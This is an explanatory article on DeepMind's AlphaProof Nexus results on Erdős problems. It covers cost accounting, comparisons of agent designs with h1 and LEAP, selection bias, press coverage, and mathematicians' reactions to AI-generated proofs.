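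The published cost figures for the two agents that use AlphaProof exclude the cost of running it. AlphaProof runs on Google's own chips, and DeepMind estimates that it used about 27.5 chip-hours per problem, or $60. The figures also exclude the cost of the computers that run Lean and of the people who wrote the Lean statements, built the agents and checked the results.

The largest omission is the failed searches. DeepMind had to run the full-featured agent on all 353 statements to find the nine it could prove. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every run cost $300:

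$$\frac{353\times\$300}{9}\approx\$11{,}800\ \text{per solved problem}.$$

The real figure could well be higher, because failed searches run to the limit of 3,000 episodes, while successful ones stop once they find a proof. If each failure cost $1,000, the total would be about $347,000, or $38,500 per solved problem. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems took "a significant computational investment", but give no total.

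A few hundred dollars is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating one of the nine proofs, but not of attempting a new list of open problems.

The cost varied a lot among the solved problems. The second part of problem 741 cost less than $25 on average with every agent, while problem 152 cost roughly $1,000 with the most expensive set-ups. The cost could also differ by hundreds of dollars between runs of the same agent on the same problem.

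### Four agents on nine problems

After the main run, DeepMind ran all four agents on the nine statements that the full agent had solved, to test how much of the full agent's design had been necessary. Agent A is the basic one, B adds AlphaProof to it, C instead adds the shared pool of sketches, and D, the full agent, has both.

Agents C and D need a team, because their subagents share sketches. DeepMind made ten attempts at each problem with each of these agents, using ten subagents per attempt. The subagents of A and B never communicate, so DeepMind could run 100 of them one at a time on each problem and sort them into imaginary teams afterwards. (Tsoukalas and colleagues write that a team of *K* subagents is a group of 100/*K* attempts, but that is the number of groups, not their size.)

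A team succeeds if any of its members finds a proof, and the cost of that proof is what all the members had spent by then. For example, if ten subagents each spend $10 an hour and the first to find a proof does so after three hours, the proof costs $300, although that subagent spent only $30.

Here is how often each agent succeeded in ten tries, where a try for A or B is a team of ten:

| Problem | A: basic | B: with AlphaProof | C: with shared pool | D: full |
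|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (i) | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12 (ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741 (i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 741 (ii) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The basic agent solved all nine problems, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call surprising. They had used the full agent for the expensive search because simple loops were doing badly on competition problems when they planned the project. They credit the improvement since then to better language models and the compiler's feedback.

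The AlphaProof Nexus paper reports that agents A and B cost two to five times as much as the full agent on problems 125 and 138, and were much slower. On the other problems, the full agent cost about twice as much as A and B. A and B were about equally efficient on most problems, but B was more efficient on problem 125 and the second part of problem 12.

The shared pool did not help on its own. Agent C did not succeed more often than the basic agent on any of the nine problems, and it was the only agent that failed completely on one of them. DeepMind also ran the full agent with a single subagent, which drew its next sketch from the pool instead of continuing its last one, and this version did worse than the basic agent. With three or six subagents, the full agent was more efficient on the easier problems but no better than a team of ten on the hardest.

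The choice of language model mattered far more. DeepMind tested the basic agent with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with 100 attempts per problem and a 24-hour limit. It solved none of the problems with either model. Adding AlphaProof to the agent with 3.0 Flash still produced no solutions. AlphaProof alone also solved none of the nine, even with about 64 chip-hours per problem, more than twice what it used as a tool for the agent. AlphaProof can fill gaps in a good plan, but on these problems it needed a strong language model to supply the plan.

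### What the cost comparison hides

Like the headline price, the cost comparison has the weakness of counting only successful tries. This makes little difference on most of the nine problems, where nearly every try succeeded, but it matters a great deal on problems 125 and 152.

On problem 125, it would take an average of ten teams of the basic agent to produce one proof, compared with two teams of the full agent. If a failed try costs as much as a successful one, the full agent's cost advantage is five times as large as the published costs indicate, so a twofold saving per successful try becomes a tenfold saving per proof. On problem 152, the basic agent succeeded eight times as often as the full agent. If the full agent's successful try cost twice as much there, its cost per proof, including failed tries, was about sixteen times as high.

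These rates come from only ten tries each. If the two agents were equally good, a gap as large as the 5 successes to 1 on problem 125 would still appear about one time in seven, and a gap as large as the 8 to 1 on problem 152 about one time in 180. The success rates are therefore stronger evidence that the full agent is worse on 152 than that it is better on 125, although the costs and running times also favor it on 125.

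### How DeepMind chose the nine problems

The basic agent did everything the full agent had done, usually at a lower cost. These results don't necessarily mean that a simple loop is now enough or that DeepMind could have skipped building the full agent.

But the nine problems were selected because the full agent had solved them, so the basic agent could at best match it. DeepMind doesn't report running the basic agent on the other 344 problems, so it's unknown whether it can solve any of them.

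This could easily have happened with problem 152. The full agent failed on it in nine of its ten later attempts. If the original search in February had also failed, problem 152 would now be one of the 344 failures, and the results would not show that a team of basic agents usually solves it.

The repeat attempts also suggest that the full agent was lucky with this particular set. Adding up its success rates, a new pass over the nine problems would solve about seven on average. It would solve all nine only about 3% of the time. There were probably other problems among the 353 on which the agent had a modest chance and missed. (The limits may have differed, which weakens this argument. DeepMind stopped the later runs after 48 hours, while it describes the limit for the original search as 3,000 episodes.)

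This selection favors the full agent, so the basic agent's nine out of nine is a stronger result than it first appears. It still doesn't show which agent would solve more problems in a new collection, because the full agent might solve more like 125, or the basic agent more like 152.

A direct comparison would run both agents on a random sample of the 344 unsolved problems. With a limit of $300 per agent per problem, a sample of 50 would cost at most $30,000, plus the cost of running AlphaProof. But at success rates of a few percent, the agents might solve none of the 50, so a useful test would probably need most of the 344.

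Adamczewski's study of the OEIS conjectures comes closer, because a simple agent tried the whole collection, including those that DeepMind's full agent had failed to solve. The simple agent solved many more than the full agent, but it used newer models and extra tools.

### h1: a simple loop with better tools

On 30 October 2026, the Meta team that had rebuilt the basic agent as h1 published a comparison that used the same model throughout. Besides the Mathlib search and the notes between rounds, h1 has a tool for testing fragments of Lean outside the main file.

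Moalla and colleagues ran h1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on six of the nine statements: both parts of problem 12, and problems 26, 125, 138 and 152. They rebuilt the starting files from DeepMind's public release, removing the proofs, and also the answers where the agent was meant to find them. They made sixteen attempts at each problem.

The results on five of the six problems, leaving out 125, were:

| Agent | Success rate | Mean cost of a success |
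|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| DeepMind's basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| DeepMind's full agent, one attempt with ten subagents | 76% | $317 |

The $317 leaves out AlphaProof, which would add roughly $60. The costs follow DeepMind's method, so they cover only the successes. Moalla and colleagues also calculated h1's cost with failures included, which was $138 per attempt, but they couldn't do the same for DeepMind's agents because DeepMind hasn't published what its failed attempts cost.

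With one attempt at each of the six problems, h1 succeeded 69% of the time, the full agent 72% and the basic agent 36%. The full agent's attempt used ten subagents, while the other two used one. With ten attempts per problem, h1 and the basic agent were almost equal, at 83% and 82%. So h1's better tools and longer attempts made it much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but didn't let it solve problems that the basic agent couldn't.

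Part of the difference may come from persistence. For single attempts by the basic agent, DeepMind published results only at a fixed budget, whereas Moalla and colleagues measured how h1's success rate rose as they let an attempt continue. On the five problems, counting failures, one long attempt reached 82.5% for $138, while a team of three needed $202 to do at least as well. With more money, repeated attempts reached higher rates. A long attempt can abandon a bad approach and start another, but unlike a fresh attempt, it keeps its old notes.

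The prompts also affected the results. h1's detailed prompts describe the tools and the rules, and instruct the model not to give up because a problem is open. With a limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with these prompts did better on the six problems than six attempts with one-line prompts. So even a simple loop takes some design work. Moalla and colleagues compared prompts on the same six problems they used to compare agents, so their results may also slightly overstate how well h1 performs.

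### The timeouts on problem 125

All sixteen of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended in Lean timeouts. By default, h1 gives Lean 20 minutes to check the working file and 10 minutes for a separate fragment. After a timeout it restarts Lean and tries to continue, but repeated failures end the attempt.

Moalla and colleagues count these attempts as failures and attribute them to a limitation of their interface. They are right to include them in the overall success rate, since an agent that crashes hasn't proved anything. But the timeouts are weak evidence of whether a simple loop can find the mathematics, which DeepMind's basic agent did in one team out of ten.

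Moalla and colleagues left problem 125 out of the cost comparison because an agent with no successes has no average cost of success. As a result, the table above omits the problem on which the full agent had its clearest advantage and covers only the five that suit simple loops best.

### Could the published proofs have helped?

DeepMind's proofs had been online for months when Moalla and colleagues published their results. Moalla and colleagues ran their experiments without internet access and with no solutions stored on the computer. The model still used Lean to search the file system, and they then changed the prompt to tell it that there was nothing to find.

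The proofs could also have reached a model through its training data. This seems unlikely for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it found the proofs and so was trained before they existed. This argument fails only if Google later retrained the model under the same name. Moalla and colleagues warn that the companies don't disclose their training data and that release dates can't show for certain what it contains.

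Gemini's training data may well have included older literature, such as the 1970 paper with the blocks that nearly solve problem 12. That would have helped DeepMind's agents and h1 equally, so it would affect how impressive the proofs are but not which design is better.

Moalla and colleagues also tried h1 on 236 open statements from Formal Conjectures, this time with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. h1 settled eight, or 3.4%. One concerns the van der Waerden numbers *W*(*k*) of problem 138. The earlier lower bound was proportional to 2<sup>*k*</sup>, and h1 proved that *W*(*k*)/2<sup>*k*</sup> tends to infinity. Two of the eight were graph conjectures whose Lean statements first needed correcting.

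This is better evidence for simple loops than the six reruns, because the problems weren't chosen from ones an elaborate agent had already solved. The rate isn't comparable with DeepMind's 2.5%, since the model and the problem set both differ.

### LEAP: the same nine proofs without AlphaProof

A second system from Google has proved all nine statements. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro without AlphaProof or any other specialized prover. They gave it the statements and definitions from Formal Conjectures, but no reference proofs or web search. They note that they tested only the nine solved statements, not the whole collection, so their result has the same selection problem. They don't report what the nine proofs cost or how many attempts were needed.

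LEAP is more complex than a simple loop. It first tries to prove a theorem directly, writing an argument in prose and translating it into Lean. If that fails, it breaks the theorem into lemmas and treats each one the same way. It keeps all the lemmas in a network, so a lemma proved for one plan is available to every other plan. In a separate call, the model reviews each breakdown and rejects lemmas that are no easier than the theorem.

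The review addresses the fault that DeepMind found in its own failed sketches, where one unproved lemma restated the whole problem. Kung and colleagues tested it on a hard problem from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. LEAP found a proof within two attempts with the review, but failed eight times without it. In one of the failed attempts, the agent unfolded a definition to get a new lemma, then folded it up again and returned to the original statement.

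Another experiment compared LEAP with a version that couldn't share lemmas between plans, using 60 olympiad-style problems. Sharing raised the success rate from 73% to 83% on the easier half and from 40% to 57% on the harder half. Both experiments show that structure can help an agent that already breaks theorems into lemmas, but not that an agent has to work that way.

The Putnam results suggest that it is often enough to let a model see Lean's errors and keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the twelve 2025 problems when Kung and colleagues had it write complete Lean proofs without feedback, even with 128 tries at each. LEAP solved all twelve. Moalla and colleagues report that h1, which let the same Gemini model see Lean's errors and keep working, also solved all twelve, at an average cost of about $7 each.

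Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with more elaborate systems on 707 problems and found only two that an elaborate system had solved and h1 had not. One was a theorem in group theory. A system that split the theorem into 32 parts had proved it with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, but h1 failed in eleven attempts with the same model, which cost about $6,000 in total. It then proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

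The other was problem 125. LEAP proved it without AlphaProof, so the specialized prover isn't essential even for this problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, it remains the best example of organizing the search seeming to help. The full agent solved it in half of its attempts, while the only simple loop known to have solved it with that model needed a hundred subagents to get one successful team.

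## How mathematicians, the press and DeepMind judged the results

DeepMind gave its own verdict in May, when Tsoukalas and colleagues saw in the basic agent's success "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops" as language models improve. DeepMind had good reason to prefer the opposite conclusion, since AlphaProof is itself a specialized system. Later results from simple loops, on the OEIS conjectures and in Meta's h1, support DeepMind's conclusion.

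Bloom and the users of his site responded to the proofs mainly with more mathematics. Their comments on problems 12, 138, 741 and 846 pointed out no errors, but some showed that the answer had been easier to find than anyone had realized.

### Checking the press coverage

The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* is one of the more careful news reports. It gives the number of failures and explains that the simplest agent could also prove all nine statements. But it says that humans "only step in at the very end to check the results", which is wrong for the Erdős problems. Volunteers wrote the Lean statements before the search began, and people changed the meaning of "density" in two of them after the agent's first proofs.

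Checking the results at the end also takes substantial work. People don't have to read a formal proof line by line, but they still have to compare the formal statement with the original question and search the literature for earlier proofs.

DeepMind's researchers, quoted by The Decoder, make the narrower claim that formal verification is "a filter for determining which proofs merit human review". It filters out mistakes, but not correct proofs of faulty or uninteresting statements.

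Some coverage also misreported the cost. Aarhus University gives "a few hundred dollars per problem" as the typical cost for both the Erdős problems and the 44 OEIS conjectures, but the preprint gives that figure only for the Erdős problems. The OEIS proofs were far cheaper.

The Decoder wrote in its subtitle that the problems "have stumped mathematicians for decades". They are decades old, but few people seem to have tried some of them. The Decoder also wrote that DeepMind's success rate, 9 out of 353, almost exactly matches Tao's estimate that AI succeeds on 1 to 2% of Erdős problems. I wouldn't read much into the match, because DeepMind's rate depends on which questions volunteers happened to write in Lean.

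### Hassabis on Erdős problems and general intelligence

Four days after the preprint appeared, people on X were sharing a quotation in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reportedly said that today's systems are nowhere near artificial general intelligence (AGI), however many Erdős problems you solve. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, shared it to challenge the journalist Kevin Roose's view that AGI is near. Readers that week could easily have taken the quotation for a comment on AlphaProof Nexus.

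Hassabis's remark was four months old. He made it in the week of 19 January, in an interview recorded live at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The interviewer published the transcript on 29 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). DeepMind didn't run its agent on the 353 Erdős statements until early February, so Hassabis can't have been judging those results.

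Kantrowitz had asked him about a suggestion by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the world had more or less passed AGI already. Hassabis disagreed. He defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. Proving a conjecture would not be enough. The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture of its own, or a new theory of physics as Einstein did, or a new genre of art. Today's systems, he said, were "nowhere near that", and he went on:

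> Doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve

He added that it was good to do such things, but that they were far from true invention, or from what the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan could have done. The version on X left out the praise and replaced "that" with "[AGI]". The replacement is fair, because he was explaining what he meant by AGI. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, also reports that he said current systems are nowhere near AGI.

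Hassabis's list of what was missing began with continual learning. A language model can look something up, but doing so doesn't change the model. He also wanted better memory, which would keep the important things instead of storing everything, and better reasoning and planning over long periods. Kahn adds the ability to learn from just a few examples. Hassabis suspected that all this would take one or two more big breakthroughs, although he was sure that large models like today's would be a key component. His definition of AGI also includes physical skills, and he thought robotics was still far behind.

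AlphaProof Nexus has the first of these limitations. Gemini doesn't change during a search, so proving problem 138 doesn't make it better at problem 152.

His choice of example may go back to October 2025, when Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted a misleading message about ten Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's models had found most of the solutions by searching the literature, and the message led to a public quarrel with Hassabis.

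By his standard, none of DeepMind's nine Erdős proofs counts as invention, because other people posed the questions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fall short for the same reason, since the conjecture was Riemann's. The standard concerns what AGI should include, so it is of little use for judging how good AI has become at proving theorems.

By May, Hassabis also seemed to expect AGI sooner. In January he had told Kantrowitz that it was five to ten years away. In an interview after Google's developer conference in May, he said that it could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios (2026). Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him on a "soft self-improvement" already under way, in which coding agents make engineers much more productive. The change may be smaller than it looks, since Kahn reports that in January Hassabis also gave AGI a 50% chance "within the decade". Still,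 people who shared the old quotation in May to show that AGI was distant left out what he said that same week.

### The unit distance conjecture

DeepMind's preprint came out the day after OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which made a comparison hard to avoid.

The conjecture concerns *n* points in the plane and the number of pairs that are exactly 1 apart. If the points form a large square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1, which makes about 2*n* pairs. A finer grid gives more pairs. With a spacing of 1/5, each point away from the edge has twelve others at distance 1, because you can go five steps along one axis, or three along one and four along the other. That makes about 6*n* pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each has 36 others at distance 1, which makes about 18*n* pairs.

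Finer and finer grids make the multiple of *n* as large as you like, but it grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does fundamentally better. For any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, he expected the number of pairs to stay below *n*<sup>1.01</sup> once *n* is large enough. The disproof means that for some fixed exponent above 1, arbitrarily large sets of points have more pairs than this limit allows.

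Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Related techniques solved other important problems within days, and within weeks people had substantially improved the original result. None of DeepMind's nine Erdős proofs has had a comparable effect.

### One famous proof or many checked ones

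The Decoder judged results like OpenAI's to be in some ways more impressive than DeepMind's, because the model had to sustain the whole argument in ordinary language without a compiler to check each step. That is only partly right, because Lean also makes proofs harder to write. It catches false steps but doesn't suggest good ones, and the prover has to spell out details that a human reader would accept at once. The Lean version of the unit distance proof is so long that a system that had to write it in Lean from the start would very probably have failed.

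The best argument for working in prose is that the model can use any theorem in the literature, whether or not Mathlib contains it, and that mathematicians can read the result and use its ideas elsewhere, as they did within days. Bubeck also argues that OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics, so progress should carry over to other sciences. A system built around Lean has no obvious equivalent in biology, where no compiler can check a hypothesis.

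The best argument for Lean is that it can check proofs of results that aren't famous enough to attract expert readers. Experts will gladly read a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, but few would volunteer to referee hundreds of machine-written proofs about integer sequences, most of which might be wrong. Lean allowed DeepMind to run its agent on 845 statements from the two collections and ask people to look only at those for which it returned a complete proof. A mathematician can also use one of the results as a lemma without having to trust the model or the company.

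The two announcements are not a fair test of the two methods, however. The companies used different models on different problems, and OpenAI reported a single success without saying how many failures it had, which is one of Tao's complaints about such evidence. The methods can also be combined. The Decoder pointed out in May that OpenAI could add Lean to its system, and by October many of OpenAI's proofs came with a Lean version. Bérczi has worked with both kinds of system, and Aarhus University describes them as complementary.

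### The *Science* article and OpenAI's October release

*Science* published the AlphaProof Nexus article on 8 October with a commentary in the same issue. According to *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题*, Zhang Jiaxin's (2026) report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, the commentary's main point was that AI for research-level mathematics had arrived. That would have been a bold claim in May, but hardly anyone could dispute it by October, because OpenAI had released hundreds of proofs two days before the article appeared.

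The mathematicians whom the Science Media Center Germany consulted about the article were more reserved. Schmitt and colleagues saw clear progress but did not think the systems so far could replace people. They also advised researchers to think about data protection, which is sensible if using the best system means giving a company their unpublished ideas.

Nobody praised AlphaProof Nexus in terms like those Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University used for one of the proofs in OpenAI's release, which contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. He said that for a human "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked", according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

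The objections to OpenAI's release were about openness and checking. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the complaint that outsiders can't use the model. Outsiders can't use AlphaProof Nexus either, though DeepMind disclosed more about its method than OpenAI did. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its results.

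They also noted, four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statements matched the original problems. When more than 150 Lean proofs arrive at once, checking their statements becomes the slow part. Tao had warned of this in August. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, he expects a shortage of proofs to give way to an overload, with mathematicians deciding which results matter and how to present them.

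### Will people still want to understand the proofs?

Zhang reports a different worry among some mathematicians, that heavy use of AI could weaken people's drive to explore problems and understand proofs. DeepMind's team replies that even the agent's failed attempts can help mathematicians understand a problem and find new ideas.

The reply doesn't fully answer the worry, because a failed attempt can help only someone who still wants to study it, and the fear is that fewer people will. DeepMind's own results offer evidence for both sides. If everyone had stopped once Lean had verified the proof, nobody would have noticed the much simpler route to problem 12 through the 1970 construction. In quantum optics, Krenn and his colleagues did study the Lean proof closely, but they had cared about the question for years before the agent answered it.

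Etingof and Gerovitch of MIT argue in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that the profession should stop organizing itself around who proved what first. They think the main task is to preserve people's ability to develop, understand and communicate mathematics, not to compete with machines at producing theorems. They want departments to rely less on papers when hiring and more on talks, discussion and oral exams, where candidates have to show that they understand the work.

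Ben Green, whose problem 57 the agent helped to settle, and his Oxford colleague Jon Keating convened a meeting on AI at the Royal Society in the autumn. Green opened it by saying there was potential for a golden age, "but much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026).

After 32 mathematicians met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October, Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with experts in each subject guiding the construction of reusable libraries. DeepMind's search did little to build such libraries. It proved each theorem separately, and somebody would still have to pick out the lemmas worth keeping and rewrite them for general use.
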